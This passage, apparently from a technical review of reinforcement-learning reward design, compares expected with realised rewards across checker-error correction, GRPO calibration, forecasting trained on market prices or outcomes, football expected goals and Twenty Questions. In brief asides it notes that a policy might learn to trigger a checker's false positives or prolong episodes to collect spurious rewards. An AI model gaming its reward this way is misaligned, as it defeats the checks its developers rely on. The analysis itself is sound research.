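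The table gives cumulative regret in thousands, averaged over 30 runs. Cumulative regret is the total extra cost compared with the best decisions.

| Task | Outcomes only (α = 1) | Mixture | Model only (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing 2 of 15 items | 400 | 168 | 199 |
| Shortest path | 1,810 | 1,500 | 1,580 |
| Pricing | 85.5 | 70.0 | 70.2 |
| Energy scheduling | 160,000 | 38,500 | 35,000 |

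The model accounts for most of the improvement. Adding realised outcomes helped somewhat on the first two tasks and made little difference on the others, and the gains on the first two are small compared with the variation between runs. When the system observed the cost of each selected item, the model alone had lower average regret than the mixture on all four tasks. The code rescaled the two gradients to equal length before mixing them, so α weighted only their directions. The convergence proof does not cover this rescaling.

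### Correcting a checker by its error rates

A learner can also make the opposite trade and accept more variance to remove bias. For a checker with a known false positive rate ρ⁺ and false negative rate ρ⁻, Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replace the verdict v, which is 1 or 0, with

r̂ = (v − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻).

Suppose 10% of wrong answers are accepted (ρ⁺ = 0.1) and 20% of right answers are rejected (ρ⁻ = 0.2). The corrected reward is then 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. The average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Wang and colleagues extend the method to rewards with more than two levels by inverting the matrix of error probabilities.

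The division multiplies the variance of the verdict by 1/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)². This factor is about 2 in the example, but it is 100 if the error rates add up to 0.9, and it grows without limit as their sum approaches 1. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest mixing the corrected reward with the uncorrected one, which lowers the variance but adds some bias.

With a baseline, random errors at the same rates for every answer only shrink the average update, so correcting them has the same effect as raising the learning rate and does not change the update's relative noise. The correction matters more when error rates differ between subjects. If 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ is 0.9 in mathematics and 0.4 in science, uncorrected rewards give mathematics 2.25 times the weight it should have relative to science. Subtracting ρ⁺ can also matter in tasks with many steps. If a sensor wrongly reports a reward of 1 on a tenth of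 steps, the learner can increase its total reward by prolonging the episode.

Wang and colleagues report that the correction raised PPO's average score on five Atari games by 84.6 per cent at an error rate of 10 per cent and by 80.8 per cent at 30 per cent. When the error rates are unknown, they are estimated from repeated observations of the same state and action, which works only if the true reward is deterministic. In the two-option problem, a reported 0 after choosing A could be a false report or a true reward of 0 that occurred by chance, and repeated plays cannot distinguish the two.

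In RLVR, the correction must come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. Gupta and Joshi review a method by Cai and colleagues that needs only the false negative rate and estimates it by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small language model. The method raised accuracy from 20.4 to 31.2 per cent when the checker rejected right answers because of their format. Corrections of this kind gained 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers and up to 6.7 points with learned reward models. Even with the true error rates, they failed when the answer key contained the policy's typical mistakes, because the errors then depended on the question. Nobody has tested them against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

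## Experiments that compare expected with realised rewards

Researchers can compare expected and realised rewards cleanly by training the same policy twice on the same tasks and changing only the reward. Forecasting suits this test. A forecaster should report a probability, but the event either happens or doesn't, so a reward based on the outcome always depends partly on luck. For many events, a betting market also provides an estimate of the probability, which can replace the outcome in the reward.

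### Arithmetic answers as probabilities

The true probabilities of real events are almost never known, so Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, built an artificial task with known probabilities. Levy kept the GSM8K word problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage, so if the answer to a problem is 40, the correct forecast is 40 per cent.

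Levy then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with GRPO, using one of three rewards. The probability reward was the negative squared difference between the model's answer and the correct probability. The coin-flip reward used the same formula but replaced the correct probability with a random outcome, which was 100 with that probability and 0 otherwise. The format reward depended only on whether the answer was in the right form.

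Squared distance is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. As in reward-model training, randomness in the outcome adds the same amount to every forecast's average squared error. The coin-flip and probability rewards therefore give the same average gradient, as long as the learner only subtracts a baseline from them.

The coin-flip reward is much noisier than the probability reward. Suppose the correct answer is 40 and the model sometimes answers 50. Under the probability reward, the correct answer always scores 0.01 higher. Under the coin-flip reward, it scores 0.09 higher when the event doesn't happen (60 per cent of the time) and 0.11 lower when it does. The average difference is still 0.01, but its standard deviation is 0.098, so the learner needs 96 such problems to bring the standard error down to 0.01.

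Levy drew one outcome per problem, so every answer in a GRPO group shared the same random outcome. The resulting noise can be averaged out only by using more problems, not by generating more answers to each one.

After 512 problems, the model trained on the probability reward gave the exact answer about 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 67.5 per cent for the format-only reward. The coin-flip reward averaged 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs, which puts it four standard deviations below the probability reward. Levy also concludes that the coin flips usually did more harm than good, but their average is only one standard deviation below the format-only result, which comes from a single run.

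The task is noisier than many real forecasting problems. The outcome of an event with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is at least 0.1875 when p is between 0.25 and 0.75, but only 0.0475 when p is 0.05.

### How GRPO makes forecasts overconfident

The coin-flip runs were also hampered by GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.4 and a group contains two forecasts, 0.3 and 0.4. The lower forecast scores 0.07 better when the event doesn't happen and 0.13 worse when it does. The larger but rarer loss outweighs the gains, so the correct forecast, 0.4, has the better average score. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gains and losses equal in size. Because the lower forecast scores better 60 per cent of the time, the average update then favours it.

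The same thing happens in larger groups. Let y be the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let the forecasts in a group be q + dᵢ, where the deviations dᵢ are small and average zero. After subtracting the mean reward, forecast i has an advantage of about 2(y − q)dᵢ. This averages 2(p − q)dᵢ, which is zero for every forecast when q = p, so learning stops at the true probability. The standard deviation of the rewards is about 2|y − q|σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the forecasts. Dividing by it leaves dᵢ/σ if the event happens and −dᵢ/σ if it doesn't, for an average of

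(2p − 1) dᵢ/σ.

This no longer depends on q. Whatever the forecast's current value, the updates push it towards 0 if p is below 0.5 and towards 1 if p is above 0.5.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this overconfidence in language models trained to predict random yes-or-no outcomes. They rewarded each model with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome. GRPO produced highly overconfident forecasts, while PPO and RLOO produced well-calibrated ones. Bereket and Leskovec traced the difference to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They also suggest estimating the probabilities first and then training on those estimates, which amounts to using an expected reward.

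In Levy's experiment, the division only changes the size of updates that already point the right way when the reward is a probability, but it pushes answers towards 0 or 100 when the reward is a coin flip. The ten-point gap therefore reflects both noise and a biased update, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets keeping the division and accepts that it weakens the outcome-based results.

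### Training on market prices

Levy next turned to real events, using the 512 yes-or-no questions with the highest trading volume on the prediction market Polymarket. A share there pays one dollar if the event happens, so its price is roughly the market's estimate of the probability. The models received each question with a short summary of relevant news. For a price m and a forecast q, the reward was

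m log q + (1 − m) log(1 − q),

with a floor of −5. If the price equals the true probability, this is exactly the expected logarithmic score, with the outcome noise averaged out. The models also don't have to wait for the event, which may be months away.

The table gives the average score, where higher is better.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.661 | −0.415 |
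| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no extra training | −0.62 | – |

All three Qwen models overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. Levy measured the final scores on the last 128 questions of a single pass, before the models had trained on them. Eight of the 1,024 news summaries prepared for the experiments revealed the price or something close to it. Levy calculated that these leaks could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039, much less than the Qwen models' lead of 0.2 to 0.3 over Claude.

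The results show that small models can learn to predict prices, but not that they became better at predicting events, because Levy used the same prices for training and scoring. Suppose the market prices an event at 0.9 when its true probability is 0.8. Scored against the price, a forecast of 0.9 gets −0.325 and a forecast of 0.8 gets −0.362. Scored against real outcomes, they average −0.545 and −0.500, so the forecast of 0.8 is better. If the market has a systematic bias, a model that learns the bias in training will score higher on the test. Claude may have lost partly because it disagreed with the market where the market was wrong.

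Levy attributes the similar final scores of the three model sizes to the limited information in the summaries. The scoring scale may also partly explain them, since even a prediction that exactly matches a price of 0.9 scores only −0.325, which may have left the models little room to improve. With longer summaries, Claude's score rose more than the trained models' scores did.

Before these runs, Levy had tried training on resolved questions from two other forecasting sites, Manifold and Metaculus. The models could look up old versions of Wikipedia articles, but ended up answering 50 per cent to every question. Levy blames the noise in the outcomes, but the questions and the sources of information also differed from those in the Polymarket runs. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't explain the failure, since it tends to push forecasts away from 50 per cent. Perhaps the models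 found too little useful information in the articles.

### Training on resolved outcomes

Other researchers have had more success training on real outcomes. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions, and later added about 100,000 automatically generated ones. The reward was minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. They trained on each question once, in chronological order, and gave the model news headlines from before the forecast date.

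Standard GRPO made the model overconfident, with 39.3 per cent of its forecasts below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent. Without the division by the standard deviation, the share was 7.9 per cent. Turtel and colleagues also used ReMax, which subtracts a baseline but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Gibberish and unexplained answers had become a problem, so they added penalties for both in the longer runs.

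They tested the models on 1,265 later questions. The table gives the Brier score and the calibration error, which measures how much forecast probabilities differ from actual frequencies. Lower is better for both.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
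| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Outcome rewards clearly worked in this test on real events, where the ReMax forecasts beat o1 by a statistically significant margin. Levy had described results from outcome rewards as weaker than those of larger models and attributed the gap to outcome noise. The best models here trained on about 200 times as many questions as Levy's, enough to average out much more of the noise.

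*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) needed far fewer questions. It used GRPO with a Brier reward to train a 35-billion-parameter model to search the web and forecast the answers to just over 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. Calibration improved by 30 to 40 per cent, and the model beat four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5. But its score was 0.254, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25 under the plain Brier rule, so beating the other models on these questions may not have required much forecasting skill.

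*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) objects to outcome rewards on the grounds that a lucky guess may be right and a well-supported forecast wrong. This is a problem of variance, because under a proper scoring rule a lucky guesser does worse on average than someone who reports the true probability. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that training on such a score leaves the best forecasting policy unchanged, provided that no information about the outcome leaks into the inputs. The AlphaBet system receives a reward on each date it updates its forecast, so its rewards are dense but realised. The final outcome determines all the rewards for a question, so adding more forecast dates doesn't average out the luck in that outcome.

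Market prices might still be the better training target, since they were much more accurate than any model's forecasts in Turtel and colleagues' test. But the trained model's forecasts contained some information that the prices didn't. In a simulation that placed one bet on every question, the ReMax forecasts earned $52 on stakes of $433, after an allowance for trading costs, while o1's forecasts earned $39. Nearly all the ReMax profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 per cent, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. A policy rewarded for matching prices would have lost reward for those disagreements.

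In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the choice between outcomes and prices as a trade-off between variance and bias. Prices can be wrong because of thin trading, herding or traders' mistakes. The survey also classes Levy's price reward as dense and Turtel and colleagues' outcome reward as sparse. Prices are dense in calendar time because they are available every day before an event resolves. Within an episode, however, both methods gave one reward per forecast, so the model got no signal about which step of its reasoning had helped.

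### Blending prices with outcomes

In *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) mixed the two sources to train a system that predicts whether an announced company takeover will go through. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on written reports and probabilities for past deals. This is supervised learning, not policy-gradient training, but the choice of target is the same.

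They inferred the market's probability from the target company's share price, which lies between the takeover offer and the estimated value of the shares if the deal collapses. The training target was

α × market probability + (1 − α) × outcome,

with α starting at 0.3 when the deal is announced and falling to zero as it nears completion. With α = 0.3, the target has 0.7² = 49 per cent of the outcome's variance and 30 per cent of the market's error.

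Jajal and colleagues tested the system on the real outcomes of 404 later deals, so any errors it had learned from the market would worsen its score. They used a Brier score that gives successful and failed deals equal total weight. The full system scored 0.151, compared with 0.181 for a version trained on outcomes alone. Market probabilities scored 0.229, or 0.199 after recalibration. Training partly on market data thus helped the model predict outcomes better than the market did.

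It is less clear why the blend helped. Most of the gain was in calibration, where the error fell from 0.081 to 0.039. Moving every target part of the way towards a constant, such as the 84 per cent success rate of deals, might have given some of the same benefit without using market information. Fine-tuning also teaches a model to imitate the numbers in its targets, so a model trained only on 0s and 1s may learn to write 0 or 1 instead of a probability in between. A policy-gradient learner with a proper score doesn't have this problem, so the blend may help it less.

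### Expected goals in football

An earlier use of modelled rewards comes from football, where goals are rare and often depend on luck. Analysts rate a shot by its expected goals, the estimated probability that such a shot scores. Rahimian, Oroojlooy and Toka (2021), in *Towards Optimized Actions in Critical Situations of Soccer Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to train a policy on records of 104 European matches. The policy chooses whether a player under pressure shoots, puts the ball out of play, commits a foul or loses the ball.

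They defined the value of a possession as

V(s) = P(shot | s) × P(goal | shot, s),

using one model to predict how possessions end and another to estimate expected goals. A shot earns V(s). Any other action earns V(s′) − V(s) if the team keeps the ball, where s′ is its next possession, and −0.1 if it doesn't.

This reward removes the luck of whether a particular shot goes in, but it isn't the expected number of goals from the chosen action. It multiplies the chance of scoring by the probability of a shot, even when the player has already decided to shoot. If a shot has a 10 per cent chance of scoring, but only 20 per cent of similar possessions end in a shot, the reward is 0.02 instead of 0.10. The penalty for losing the ball is also the same everywhere on the pitch, although losing it near one's own goal is more dangerous.

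Rahimian and colleagues could not test the policy in real matches, so they estimated its average reward from recorded ones, using the same reward function. They reported about 0.45 for the policy and −0.1 for the players. As with Levy's prices, this kind of test cannot reveal errors in the reward. The result is also implausible if read as goals, because one of their matches has at least 90 episodes, and 0.45 expected goals in each would add up to about 40.

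### Information rewards in Twenty Questions

In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) made one of the most direct comparisons of expected and realised rewards. They trained a small Gemma 4 model to play Twenty Questions, in which a player asks questions to identify a hidden target, such as an animal. The reward for each question was the information gained from its answer.

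Let θ be a possible target, θ* the hidden one, h the questions and answers so far, x the next question and y its answer. Kriz and colleagues used a fixed list of 200 animals, all equally likely at the start. GPT-5 estimated how likely each animal was to produce the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe". The realised reward is

r = log [ p(y|θ*,x) / p(y|h,x) ],

which is high when the answer fits the hidden animal but was unlikely given what the player knew. By Bayes' rule, it equals the increase in the log-probability of the hidden animal. The expected reward averages over all the animals and answers that are still possible:

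r̄ = Σ_θ p(θ|h) Σ_y p(y|θ,x) log [ p(y|θ,x) / p(y|h,x) ].

Suppose eight animals remain, all equally likely. A question that splits them into two groups of four always gains log 2 = 0.69 nats. "Is it a horse?" gains 2.08 nats if the answer is yes and 0.13 if it is no, for an average of 0.38. If the animal is a horse, the realised reward for this poorer question is three times that for the even split. The expected reward is higher for the even split whichever animal is the answer.

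Both training runs used the same recorded positions from 250 games, and GRPO compared eight questions for each position. The table shows how the policies did in later games. Kriz and colleagues trained the policies only on animals, so the results on celebrities show how well the skill transfers.

| Target and measure | Realised reward | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, information per question (nats) | 0.290 | 0.330 |
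| Animals, games solved | 34.0% | 43.3% |
| Celebrities, games solved | 23.3% | 17.3% |

Expected rewards also did better on both measures for plants and countries. For celebrities, realised rewards led to more solved games and slightly more information per question.

The evidence for an advantage is weaker than the gap on animals suggests. Kriz and colleagues trained only one policy with each reward, and their error bars show variation across three repeats of the evaluation, not across training runs. Each percentage comes from 150 games. If the games are independent, the 9.3-point gain on animals has a standard error of about 5.6 points, and the 6.0-point reversal on celebrities has a standard error of about 4.6, so both differences could be due to chance.

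The two rewards also had different averages. The reward calculation included all 200 animals as possible targets, but only 100 were hidden targets in the training games. Kriz and colleagues show that the average realised reward then equals the information gained about the 100 training targets plus a KL divergence. This extra term raises the average reward for questions whose answers are distributed differently among the training targets than in the full list.

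For example, suppose a question at the start of a game is true of 40 of the 100 training targets and none of the other 100 animals. Its realised reward averages 0.78 nats, more than the 0.69 for a question that divides both groups in half. Its expected reward is only 0.50, because it divides the full list unevenly. Part of the difference in results may therefore come from this mismatch between the training targets and the full list, instead of from lower variance. GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation could also have made the average updates differ. Kriz and colleagues don't claim that variance was the only cause.

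### When the list of possibilities is wrong

The expected reward is exact only under the model that defines it. To measure the effect of a poor model, Kriz and colleagues trained one policy with a list of 100 varied animals and another with a list of 100 mammals. They told both policies that the target could be any animal.

"Is it a mammal?" is a good question in the real game, but it earns almost no reward with the mammals-only list, because the answer is always yes. The policy trained on mammals solved 16.7 per cent of animal games, compared with 41.3 per cent for the policy trained on varied animals. The mammal-trained policy did worse than the untrained model when the target was not a mammal, and worse than the policy trained on varied animals even when the target was a mammal.

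This loss of 24.6 points is much larger than the 9.3 points that expected rewards gained on animals. The mammals-only list is a deliberately severe error and also restricted the targets in the training games, so the size of the loss doesn't apply to milder mistakes. But coverage also mattered in a less extreme comparison, where expanding the varied list from 100 animals to 200 barely changed the result on animals but raised the share of plant games solved from 28.0 to 40.7 per cent.

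The probabilities could also come from the policy itself, as in an earlier method called ASIG. The reward would then change during training, so its gradient would contain a second term, as VeriFree's does. Kriz and colleagues' policy did better than ASIG on animals, plants and countries, and about as well on celebrities. They suggest that GPT-5's estimates were more reliable than the small model's own. But the comparison doesn't isolate the source of the probabilities, because they trained their policy to reason before each question and trained ASIG to ask directly.

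They also trained a policy on a medical version of the game and tested it on MediQ, a benchmark in which a model questions a simulated patient. A separate model then made the diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 90.5 to 94.7 per cent on 95 dermatology cases and from 84.8 to 90.2 per cent on 92 cases from specialties outside the training data. Because the baseline was the untrained model, these results support training on information rewards but don't show that expected rewards are better than realised ones.

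### The cost of looking one step ahead

Even with a perfect model, the expected information from the next question can be the wrong reward, because some questions are useful only for choosing later ones. Kriz and colleagues showed this with Cube-NM, an artificial diagnosis task with 32 diseases and 25 tests. Each case has one of three contexts, which are unrelated to the disease. The context determines which eight of the 24 disease tests are informative. The remaining test reveals only the context.

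The context test has an expected one-step reward of exactly zero, so a policy that maximises this reward gains nothing by choosing it. A two-step reward adds the discounted information from the next test, which is much greater once the context is known. Kriz and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on each reward. The table shows how often the test results were enough to identify the disease.

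| Tests taken | One-step reward | Two-step reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 75.0% |

The two-step policy learned to start with the context test. It was slightly behind after one test but well ahead after five. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap is large and the mathematics predicts it.

The one-step reward did little harm in ordinary Twenty Questions, where an informative question usually also leaves the player in a good position for later questions. Over three questions, policies trained to look two or three steps ahead gained only about 0.01 nats more per question than the one-step policy.

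### The designs compared

The gains below use different measures and comparisons, so their sizes are not comparable between rows.

| Design | Reported result | Possible source of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Levy: known probabilities instead of coin flips | 75% of answers correct, against 65% | None in the probability reward; GRPO's division by the standard deviation biases the coin-flip runs |
| Levy: market prices | Score against prices rises from −1.661 to −0.415 for the smallest model | Market errors, hidden because the same prices provide the test |
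| Turtel and colleagues: resolved outcomes | Brier score falls from 0.215 to 0.190 | Errors in the generated questions; penalties for badly written answers |
| Jajal and colleagues: outcomes blended with market probabilities | Weighted Brier score of 0.151, against 0.181 without the blend | Up to 30% of the market's error |
| Rahimian and colleagues: expected goals | Modelled reward of 0.45, against −0.1 for the players | The value formula and fixed penalty, hidden because the same reward provides the test |
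| Kriz and colleagues: expected instead of realised information | 43.3% of animal games solved, against 34.0%; 17.3% of celebrity games, against 23.3% | The list of animals and GPT-5's estimated answers |
| Kriz and colleagues: two-step instead of one-step reward | 75.0% of diseases identified after five tests, against 30.2% | Any benefit that comes more than two steps later |
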